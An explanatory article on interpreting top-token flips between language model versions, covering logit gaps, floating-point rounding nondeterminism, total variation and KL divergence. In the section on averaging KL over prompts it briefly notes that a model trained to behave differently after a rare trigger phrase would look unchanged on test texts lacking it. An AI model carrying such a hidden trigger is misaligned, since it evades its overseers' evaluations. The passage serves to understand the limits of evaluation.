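# Does a Changed Top Token Show That a Language Model Changed Inside?

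## From internal state to top token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. The token with the highest probability is called the top token, or argmax. Much of what people report about language models is based on this token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how to use a model to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. One can quote the sentence in a prompt, such as 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:', and take as the answer whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model gives the higher probability of coming next.

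If a model answers "yes" to a question and then, after further training, answers "no", an observer will probably conclude that it changed its mind. Some research builds a similar reading into its definitions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a "belief shift" as a change in the model's stated answer, or in the action it chooses, after more text has accumulated in its context. This describes behaviour clearly but leaves open what happened inside the model between input and answer, which is what the observer's conclusion is about.

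### One prediction, step by step

In the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the prefix "So long and thanks for" as a running example. The model splits the prefix into tokens, looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which Jurafsky and Martin say usually has 12 to 96 layers or more.

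Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

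x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

(Both parts normalise their input before using it, which the formulas omit.) The vector at a position is therefore a running total of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value at a given layer and position is the hidden state.

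To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state that the last layer leaves at the last position. It normalises this vector once more, a step that *VISIT* (2023) spells out for models like GPT-2, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. If h is the normalised hidden state and uᵢ the column for token i, then, as in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the logit is the product of the two:

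zᵢ = h · uᵢ

Vocabularies commonly run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a single hidden state yields tens of thousands of logits. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the next-token probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that", so the top token is "all".

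To produce text, greedy decoding takes the top token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in this example it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Either way, the chosen token joins the prefix, and the computation runs again for the next position.

### The distance between the two leading tokens

Softmax discards some information. Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes that, in practice, only differences between logits carry meaning. A drop of 2 in the logit of "yes" is therefore uninformative until one knows how the other logits changed.

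For the top token, the difference that matters most is the one between the two leading candidates. Call their logits z₁ and z₂. The logit gap is

g = z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁ / p₂)

where the second equality follows from dividing one softmax expression by the other, since the shared denominator drops out. In the running example the logit gap is log(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. In terms of the hidden state, g = h · (u₁ − u₂): the gap depends on how far the hidden state extends along one particular direction, the difference between the two tokens' columns.

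The probability gap is p₁ − p₂, here 0.11. The two gaps always have the same sign but can differ greatly in size. If the top two tokens had probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, with the rest spread over thousands of others, the logit gap would still be 0.29 but the probability gap would be only 0.01. Since p₁ − p₂ = p₁(1 − exp(−g)), where g is the logit gap, the same logit gap gives a smaller probability gap when the model spreads its probability more widely.

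Temperature divides every logit by a positive number T before softmax, so a logit gap of g becomes g/T. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of "all" and "the" in the example become about 0.35 and 0.30; at 0.5, they become about 0.58 and 0.33. "All" stays on top because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. A low temperature can therefore make a model look much more confident without changing its top token or the hidden state behind it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested scaling as a remedy for unstable outputs. Scaling all logits up before taking the top token had no effect on how often two runs agreed.

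### Putting two runs on the same text

A flip is a change of top token between two distributions for the same position. When a model generates text freely, once two runs have written different tokens, their later positions are no longer directly comparable, because each run is continuing a different text. Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama, with greedy decoding on 100 school-level maths problems, once in each of two 16-bit number formats. The weights were the same apart from rounding. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, usually because of a single flip, and 24 of those 59 pairs of outputs differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

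Teacher forcing avoids this. The researcher fixes a text in advance and feeds it to both versions, so both see the same preceding tokens at every position, regardless of what either would have written. The name comes from training, where a network is fed the correct previous tokens while it learns to predict the next. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) credits this idea to Williams and Zipser (1989) and applies the same procedure to trained translation models, to separate new errors from those caused by a model's own earlier output.

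Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses teacher forcing to compare an original model with compressed copies of it. For most of the tests the fixed text is what the original model writes under greedy decoding. Some models that have had no instruction training fall into loops when they decode greedily, so for them Felicio uses natural text instead. With pₜ and qₜ for the two distributions at position t, and N positions in all,

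flip rate = (number of positions where argmax pₜ ≠ argmax qₜ) / N

Felicio reports the flip rate alongside measures of how much the whole distributions differ, including KL divergence. It counts single decisions and does not measure how different the texts would be if the two versions generated them on their own, because under teacher forcing a flip does not affect the next position.

### What "changed inside" can mean

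With these steps in view, the observer's claim that the model changed inside splits into three, and they need very different evidence.

The numbers in the hidden state may simply have changed, which can happen without retraining if the model is run slightly differently. A server that processes a request in a batch with others adds up the same products in a different order than when it processes the request alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the logits then differ in their last digits, and that the top token flips if the difference is large enough to reverse the order of the two leading tokens. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, changing the number format altered the hidden states on every prompt, including those on which both runs wrote identical text.

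Even a large displacement can have no effect on the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the residual stream and all the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing how the model behaves. The rotated model would have different numbers in nearly every hidden state but produce the same logits.

A stronger claim is that the representation changed, meaning what the hidden states encode or how they arrange it. Ferrando and colleagues use "representation" more broadly, as another word for the activations themselves, and use "feature" for a property of the input that the activations encode and a person could name. In their usage, any change in a hidden state is a change in representation, so a narrower sense is needed here. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too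 tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" makes it refer to the road. Suppose that by the end of the sentence a model's hidden states encode which of the two is meant. The representation has changed if a later version of the model no longer encodes this, or encodes it in a way that no longer separates the two readings, but not if only the last digits of the hidden states differ.

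Or the model's computation, the way it gets from the text to its answer, may have changed. Ferrando and colleagues show that because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head (one of the parallel units within the attention part), each feed-forward part and the original embedding. Suppose "yes" gets 3 points from a head that copies from a document in the prompt and 1 point from a feed-forward part that supplies a memorised association. In another version, the head gives 1 point and the feed-forward part gives 3. The logit is 4 in both versions, and if the other tokens' logits are also unchanged, so are all the probabilities. But the first version relies mainly on the document and the second mainly on memory, so a user who edited the document would soon notice a difference between them.

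Representation and computation often change together, since layers compute with what earlier layers have encoded. But one can change without the other. For example, a fine-tuned model might still encode a fact in its middle layers but no longer use it to produce the answer. A change in either counts here as an internal shift, but a slight movement in a hidden state alone does not.

### Where flips turn up

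Researchers report flips in several kinds of comparison, and the background against which a flip appears is not the same in each.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of a model given the same text through teacher forcing, such as a base model and its fine-tuned copy, or an original and its compressed copy. Because the text is the same, any difference in output must come from the weights or the arithmetic used to run them.

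When one model processes two different inputs, its weights stay the same but its hidden states differ as a matter of course, so the question is whether the model represented the problem differently or solved it by another route. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines 71 pairs of responses, about a fifth of all those compared, in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Excluding the final attribution, the written step-by-step reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose written reasoning differed reliably along with its answer. Written reasoning is itself output, so the similarity of two explanations is only indirect evidence about the hidden states behind them.

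In an intervention, a researcher deliberately alters the inside of the model and checks whether the top token changes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by present standards, and ran the altered models without retraining them. These kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, although altering the first layer ruined the predictions. Removing a layer changes the computation, but at most positions the top token stayed the same.

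The top token can also flip between layers while the model processes a single ordinary input. A method called the logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the hidden state after any layer, which gives a distribution as though the model ended there. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) calls the resulting logits "residual predictions". Using this method, Lad and colleagues found that the early layers make very little progress towards the final prediction and that most of it happens in the second half of the layers.

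Training checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that developers save at intervals during training. Researchers can score the same text with each checkpoint, look for the step at which the top token changed, and check whether anything else in the model changed at that step.

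## Why the top token can change when little probability moves

In any of these comparisons, a count of flips records which token led before and after, but not how much of the distribution moved. Measuring the movement takes a quantity that covers every token, and the simplest is total variation. If p and q are the distributions that two versions give at the same position, then

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

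Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability some tokens lose, others gain. The factor of one half keeps the formula from counting that probability twice. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. The probability of any set of tokens can differ between the two versions by at most the total variation. For example, if one version gives a probability of 0.30 that the next token is a digit and the total variation is 0.05, the other must give a probability between 0.25 and 0.35.

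### Three changes compared

Suppose the candidates for the next token are A, B and a remainder of other tokens, none of which ever leads. The probabilities could change between two versions in these ways, among others:

| Change | Before (A, B, rest) | After (A, B, rest) | Total variation | Logit gap of A over B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie swapped | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.025 to −0.025 | A, then B |
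| Lead cut | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.89 to 0.32 | A both times |
| Lead reversed | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.89 to −2.89 | A, then B |

In the swapped near-tie, A loses 0.01 and B gains it, so the total variation is 0.01, half the sum of the absolute differences. Telling the two versions apart reliably by sampling would take tens of thousands of draws from each. Under greedy decoding, though, the old version always outputs A and the new one always outputs B.

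When A's lead is cut, 35 times as much probability moves, but greedy decoding still outputs A. Sampling would soon show the difference, since B comes up about once in 20 draws before the change and eight times in 20 after.

Someone who hears that a model's top token changed probably pictures the reversed lead. A flip count scores the reversed lead and the swapped near-tie the same, at one flip each, and scores the cut lead zero. Total variation ranks the three changes in the order one would expect, and so does KL divergence, which the next section defines.

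### The least probability a flip can take

A flip does imply some movement, and Felicio proves how much. Let a be the original top token, and let δ be its probability gap over the runner-up. If the top token changes, then

TV ≥ δ / 2

The proof takes a few lines. Call the new top token b. Before the change, b was at best the runner-up, so δ is no larger than p(a) − p(b). After the change, b is at least as probable as a, so q(b) − q(a) is zero or more, and adding it to the right-hand side cannot break the inequality:

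δ ≤ p(a) − p(b) + q(b) − q(a) = [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)]

The first bracket is the probability the old top token lost, and the second is the probability the new one gained. The losses across all tokens add up to the total variation, and so do the gains, so neither bracket can exceed it and δ ≤ 2 TV. Felicio also checked the inequality at 2.76 million flipped positions and found no exception. Since the inequality is proved, this check mainly tests the measuring code.

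The bound of half the gap cannot be improved. If A has probability 0.41 and B has 0.40, moving 0.005 from A to B ties them at 0.405, and any further shift from A to B puts B on top. In the example where the lead was cut, the gap was 0.85, so a flip would have needed a total variation of at least 0.425. Only 0.35 moved, so B could not have come out on top however that 0.35 was distributed.

However, moving enough probability for a flip does not guarantee one, because the probability may go to the token that already leads. If (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) becomes (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), the total variation is 0.14, which is 28 times what a flip would need, but A extends its lead. An unchanged top token also does not show that little probability moved. A change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) leaves A on top with a total variation of 0.56.

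So a flip's value as evidence depends on the gap before it. If A led by 0.85 and then lost its place, at least 0.425 of the probability must have moved. If A led by 0.01, the minimum is only 0.005. If a report says that "the model's answer changed from yes to no" but doesn't give the original probabilities, readers can't infer any minimum above zero, because the gap could have been arbitrarily small.

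Du and colleagues state a matching condition for logits, which is exact where the probability bound gives only a minimum. Leaving ties aside, the top token changes if and only if some other token gains on the leader by more than its logit gap to the leader:

(change in the logit of b) − (change in the logit of a) > z(a) − z(b)

This rearranges the definition, as Du and colleagues say, but it shows what to measure. The overall size of the change in the logits doesn't determine whether the top token changes, because a shift shared by all tokens has no effect, and neither does movement among tokens that stay far below the top. If no logit moves by more than ε, a top token whose logit leads the runner-up's by more than 2ε stays on top.

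### How identical weights give different sums

The best way to test whether the top token can change without any internal shift is to run the same model on the same text twice, with the same weights. Any change in the top token then can't be due to the model learning or forgetting something. Such changes are common and come from the way computers add numbers.

Models store most of their numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format fp32 has 23 bits for the digits after the leading 1. The two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, have 10 and 7. bf16 has fewer because it uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of magnitudes. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart, and any result between two neighbours is rounded to one of them.

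Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next representable number, 1.0078, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. In fp32 both orders give the same answer.

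Every logit is a sum of products, one for each number in the hidden state, and most of the numbers inside the layers are sums of the same kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains why the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. A graphics processor carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among many cores. When many requests share a batch, each core has enough work computing whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how its terms are grouped, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment, which a user who sends the same prompt twice can't control.

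Many people had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a statement of this explanation that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues, and rejects it. Repeating one bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave the same bits every time, and a language model's ordinary forward computation hardly ever uses operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. This correction does not affect the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately varied batch size and hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

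### Ties on a coarse grid

The gap between adjacent bf16 numbers grows with their size. It is 0.0625 between 8 and 16, 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64, which matches the range of 0.0625 to 0.25 that Felicio reports for bf16 logits. The nearest values to a logit of 20 are therefore 19.875 and 20.125.

Such a grid cannot represent the gap of 0.025 between A and B in the near-tie, so their logits come out either equal or a full step apart. Felicio found that the two leading logits were exactly equal at between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. The software breaks these ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, so the top token depends as much on the vocabulary's numbering as on anything the model computed. Ties account for most of the flips when two versions differ very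 little, so Felicio recomputed the logits in fp32 for every analysis of gaps.

Yuan and colleagues report a flip between two bf16 runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, the top token was "know" with 49.75%, ahead of "have" with 43.91%. In the other, "have" led with 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap in the first run was log(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, which is one bf16 grid step for logits between 16 and 32. Lowering the logit of "know" alone by that step gives percentages very close to those in the second run. Over the five tokens listed, the total variation between the runs is about 0.031. By Felicio's bound, a flip across the first run's probability gap of 0.058 needs at least 0.029, so only slightly more probability moved than the minimum needed.

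In bf16, "know" was one rounding step from losing the top rank, even though it led by nearly six percentage points. A reader who saw only the first run might well take that lead as the model's clear preference.

### From one flip to another text

To see how much a model's answers to identical requests vary, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Each time, the model wrote 1,000 tokens with greedy decoding. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most frequent appeared 78 times.

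All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They then split on his birthplace, with 992 runs continuing with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this difference doesn't suggest that the model held two views on where Feynman was born. But from that token on, the runs were continuing different prefixes, and further near-ties produced more variants. When the team replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

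Small flip rates are enough to produce this. If each position flips with probability r, independently of the others, the share of texts of n tokens that contain at least one flip is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a flip rate of 0.2% and texts of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 86% as the share of texts with at least one flip. Real flips are not independent, and the share will be lower where they cluster, but the formula shows how two runs can differ in most of their outputs and in almost none of their top tokens.

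Yuan and colleagues measured the effect across realistic changes of set-up. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, under 12 configurations that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave diverging outputs on over 90% of 500 maths problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Storing the weights in bf16 but doing all the arithmetic in fp32 kept the figure below 3.4%, so rounding during the computation caused the divergence, not the precision of the stored weights.

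The flips sometimes changed the final scores. On 30 competition problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in bf16 and zero in fp32. Each answer on this test is worth 3.3 points, which magnifies the effect. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

The reasoning models varied more than the other two, which Yuan and colleagues connect with the often minimal difference between their two leading probabilities. Length could also explain the variation, since the reasoning models were allowed to write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, and a longer text has more chances to flip. Du and colleagues compared models per step, which length does not affect in the same way. At equal model size, their reasoning models had a logit gap below 0.001 about 1.7 times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned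 models. Narrow gaps and length probably both contribute to the variation.

### Why some positions flip and others do not

Rounding differs at every position, but most top tokens stay the same. Du and colleagues studied what distinguishes the positions where the top token changes. They compared bf16 with fp16 on six models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a further check at 12 billion, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. The upper end of that range comes from Qwen models that they treat as a separate case. One of these diverged at the first token on every prompt, which looks more like a model that does not work properly in one of the formats than a series of near-ties.

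For TinyLlama, they measured how far apart the two runs' hidden states were after each of the 22 layers. They did this at the first differing token of the 59 prompts that diverged, and at a comparable step in the 41 that agreed:

| Difference between the bf16 and fp16 runs | Prompts that diverged | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states, last layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Distance between logit vectors | 4.93 | 5.56 |
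| Logit gap between the two leading tokens | 0.039 | 5.733 |

The distances are slightly smaller in the diverging group, the opposite of what we would expect if unusually large internal differences had caused the flips. The logit gap is what separates the groups, differing by a factor of about 150. In 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the two leading logits were exactly equal in bf16.

Du and colleagues then tried to repair the flips by repeating the multiplication by the unembedding in fp32 whenever the logit gap fell below 0.001, which happened at roughly 1% of steps. The share of prompts with identical outputs rose from 41% to 63%. Correcting only the logits of the top two tokens worked just as well as correcting the whole vocabulary. Where this repair worked, the hidden states of the two runs were close enough to give the same top token, and the flip arose when the model converted them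 into logits.

That account does not explain the other 29 diverging prompts, where the gap was above the threshold. Du and colleagues attribute those flips to error that had built up in the layers. The threshold of 0.001 is much smaller than the spacing between bf16 numbers at the usual size of logits, so a gap above it may still be a single step. The repair also stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more, and it gained only one percentage point when one of the two runs used 8-bit numbers throughout. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that flips happen where the gap is small than the claim that they arise in the final multiplication.

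*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* found that the top token changed only where the logit gap was small. The study ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed texts in fp16, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them among the 1,405 with a logit gap below 0.05. This is consistent with the largest shift in any gap, which was 0.086.

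The study also tested the relationship from the other side, by changing the gaps and leaving the arithmetic as it was. During fine-tuning, it added a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the model's own two leading tokens were too close:

penalty = max(0, m − g)

Here g is the logit gap and m is a target gap, set at twice the 99.9th percentile of rounding shifts across positions. The penalty depends on the size of the gap, not on which token is correct. The baseline was a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same maths problems. For each copy, outputs from running alone were compared with outputs from running in batches. With the penalty, the share of outputs that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of flips fell from 197 to 128. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

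The remaining flips occurred at the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125. Training made near-ties rarer but could not change how the hardware rounds, so the remaining near-ties were just as vulnerable to rounding. This is stronger evidence about what causes flips than the correlations, because the experiment reduced near-ties, one of the two supposed causes, and flips became less frequent. However, the experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and one kind of task, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

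### The noise floor of a comparison

A flip between two versions is evidence about the versions only if the same version would not have flipped when compared with itself. The rate of these self-flips is the noise floor, and a researcher can measure it before comparing versions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* scores each text alone, scores it alone again, and then scores it in a batch. The repeat run should give zero flips, as it did in every valid run of that study. Any flips in the batch then come from the arithmetic.

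On an NVIDIA L4 graphics processor, the procedure gave 320 flips in 32,640 positions (just under 1%) for Qwen2.5-0.5B in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. If someone compared this model with a fine-tuned copy in bf16, using different batch sizes, and found that 1% of top tokens had changed, the difference in batch size would be enough to explain the result.

The floor for one set-up does not apply to another. An instruction-tuned version of the same model showed no rounding differences on texts of 512 tokens, at any of three batch sizes. On texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the logit gaps shifted in batches of 8 or 16, and none did in batches of 32. The kernel library uses the same order of addition for some shapes but not for others. The two versions being compared can also have different floors. Fine-tuning without any penalty on narrow gaps cut the number of flips by 22% because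 the model became more confident on the kind of text it had trained on.

Even when the model is unchanged, finished answers can change much more often than single tokens. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 maths problems in bf16 and fp16. It solved 9 problems only in bf16 and 10 only in fp16, so 19 results changed while the overall score moved from 27% to 28%. A researcher who thought the answers came from two different versions of the model might mistake these changes for 10 newly learned skills and 9 forgotten ones. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of results changed.

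A flip rate for each size of gap is also more useful than a single rate. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in bf16, rounding shifted the logit gap by 0.375 or less at 99.9% of positions. Rounding could therefore flip the near-tie between A and B, where the gap was 0.025. The reversed lead started from a gap of 2.89, nearly eight times 0.375, so rounding in a model that works normally is not a plausible explanation for it. Recording the old gap next to each flip makes it possible to set aside the flips that rounding could have caused.

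The batch-invariant kernels of Thinking Machines Lab can also remove the floor, but they run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26, though the team had not yet tried hard to speed them up. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making identical outputs the goal. They distinguish between runs that match bit for bit, runs that give the same distribution over outputs, and runs whose outputs mean the same thing. They argue that producing a single reproducible text per prompt hides the uncertainty in the output distribution. In their example of a rounding flip, "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499 trade places, which changes the text completely but the distribution by only 0.001.

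The two positions are compatible when the goal is to compare model versions. Fixing the order of addition ensures that every remaining flip comes from the weights, and looking at the whole distribution shows how much probability moved with each flip. Looking at the distribution is still necessary after fixing the order, because a change in the weights can reverse two nearly tied tokens as easily as a rounding error can.

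## What KL divergence between two versions measures

Total variation measures how much probability moved, regardless of where it came from. A token that falls from 0.41 to 0.40 counts as much as one that falls from 0.01 to almost nothing, although the second change makes the token nearly impossible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, separates these cases because it compares the two probabilities of each token as a ratio. If p is the original version's distribution at a position and q is the changed version's, then

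KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula can be read in terms of log-loss, the quantity that language models minimise in training. A model's log-loss on a token is −log of the probability it gave that token. If tokens are drawn from the original version's distribution p, that version's expected loss is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the expected loss of the changed version, with distribution q, is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. KL divergence is the second minus the first, which is the average extra loss from predicting those tokens with the changed version instead of the original. It is never negative, because no distribution has a lower expected loss on tokens drawn from p than p itself, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes the same quantity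 in terms of compression, as the extra length of a message when one encodes text from one model with a code built for another.

When A falls from 0.41 to 0.40 and B rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the KL divergence is 0.41 × log(0.41/0.40) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.41). The two terms nearly cancel, leaving about 0.00025 nats. When A falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and B rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the divergence is 0.34 nats. If A instead falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and B rises from 0.05 to 0.90, it is 2.46 nats. The first change flips the top token and the second doesn't, yet the first has less than a thousandth of the second's KL divergence.

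KL divergence also determines how many sampled tokens it takes to tell which version produced them. Each token drawn from the original version adds log(pᵢ/qᵢ) nats of evidence for that version, so the average evidence per token is the KL divergence. Reaching 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, takes some 40,000 tokens for the swapped near-tie, 30 for the cut lead and 4 for the reversed lead.

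### Which version supplies the weights

The formula weights each log-ratio by the first distribution, so swapping p and q usually changes the result. Suppose a rare token has a probability of 0.001 in the original version, p, and one in a billion in the changed version, q, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise proportionally to make up the difference. Then KL(p‖q) is about 0.0128 nats and KL(q‖p) is about 0.0010. The original version draws the rare token once in 1,000 times on average, and each time the changed version's loss is 13.8 nats higher than the original's. The changed version almost never draws it, so KL(q‖p) comes almost entirely from the slight rise in the other tokens' probabilities.

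The right direction depends on what one is looking for. With the original version first, KL is weighted by the original's probabilities, and it is large if the changed version gives almost no probability to tokens the original often produced. With the changed version first, KL is weighted by that version's probabilities, and it is large if the changed version often produces tokens the original hardly ever did. Someone checking whether fine-tuning introduced a new behaviour would therefore want the changed version first. Felicio puts the original first to find out how compression disturbs the original model's decisions.

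For the cut lead, the two directions give 0.34 and 0.56 nats. The second is higher because B became eight times as probable, and the changed version draws B often. The swapped near-tie and the reversed lead give the same value both ways because A and B exchange their probabilities. Reporting "the KL divergence between the two models" without a direction therefore creates no ambiguity in those two cases, but it can leave the value ambiguous by a factor of 13, as with the rare token.

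### Averaging over positions

Most published KL values are means over many positions, and very different patterns can have the same mean. If one position in 100 has a KL of 2.46 nats and the other 99 have a KL of zero, the mean is 0.0246 nats, and the changed version reverses a confident prediction once in every 100 tokens. The mean is also 0.0246 nats if every position has that value, which is roughly what happens when the top token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.84 and the second token's rises from 0.05 to 0.11. In that case, the top token may never change.

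Felicio measures this concentration with a ratio:

J = (mean of √KL over positions) / √(mean of KL over positions)

J is 1 if every position has the same KL, and it falls as the total becomes concentrated in fewer positions. It is 0.1 for the single reversal in 100 positions. Among compressed models, Felicio found a median J of 0.38 on school-level maths problems, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on natural text. The same mean KL can therefore come from a few large disturbances in one kind of text and many small ones in another.

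Percentiles help to tell a single reversal from an evenly spread change. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of KL, as well as the mean, when comparing quantized models (copies that store their weights with fewer bits). The median would be zero with one reversal in 100 positions, but 0.0246 with an even spread.

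### Whose text, and which inputs

Every mean also depends on the text it covers. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) makes this explicit by defining KL first for a single prompt x and then averaging over a distribution of prompts that is the same for all models:

KL(p, q) = average over prompts x of KL(p, q | x)

The average KL divergence between two versions depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. If the versions differ by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and agree on the rest, the average is 0.0005 nats. If the sample contains no such prompt, the average is zero. A version trained to behave differently after a rare trigger phrase would look unchanged on any set of texts without that phrase, however large the set. A low KL value is evidence that the versions behave similarly on the kind of text tested, but it is weak evidence about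 other inputs.

The measured divergence also depends on who wrote the continuation. Suppose the original version begins an answer with "Yes" and the changed version begins it with "No". If the researcher scores both on the original's answer, the disagreement shows up at the first token. After that, both versions are continuing a text that begins with "Yes", so the comparison doesn't cover what either would write after "No".

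Felicio mostly scores the original model's text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, instead scores the trained model's responses, to see how the base model's predictions would have to change for it to write them. Each choice suits its question, but the two can give different KL values for the same pair of models.

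### From single tokens to whole texts

A language model also assigns a probability to every complete text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so KL divergence obeys a chain rule. For texts of n tokens,

KL(whole texts) = Σₜ E[KL(pₜ‖qₜ)], summed over t = 1 to n

where E is the average over prefixes that the first version writes by sampling. At 0.01 nats per token, texts of 1,000 tokens have a KL of 10 nats. A typical text from the first version is then about 22,000 times as probable under that version as under the other, even though the two barely differ at any one position.

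A KL value therefore means little unless we know what unit of text it covers. Dividing by the number of tokens works only if both models split text into tokens in the same way. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* compares models that split text differently, so it divides by text length in bytes. Between Meta's Llama-3-8B and one fine-tuned copy, it gives a KL of 7 nats per text, for texts averaging 972 bytes, which is equivalent to 0.010 bits per byte.

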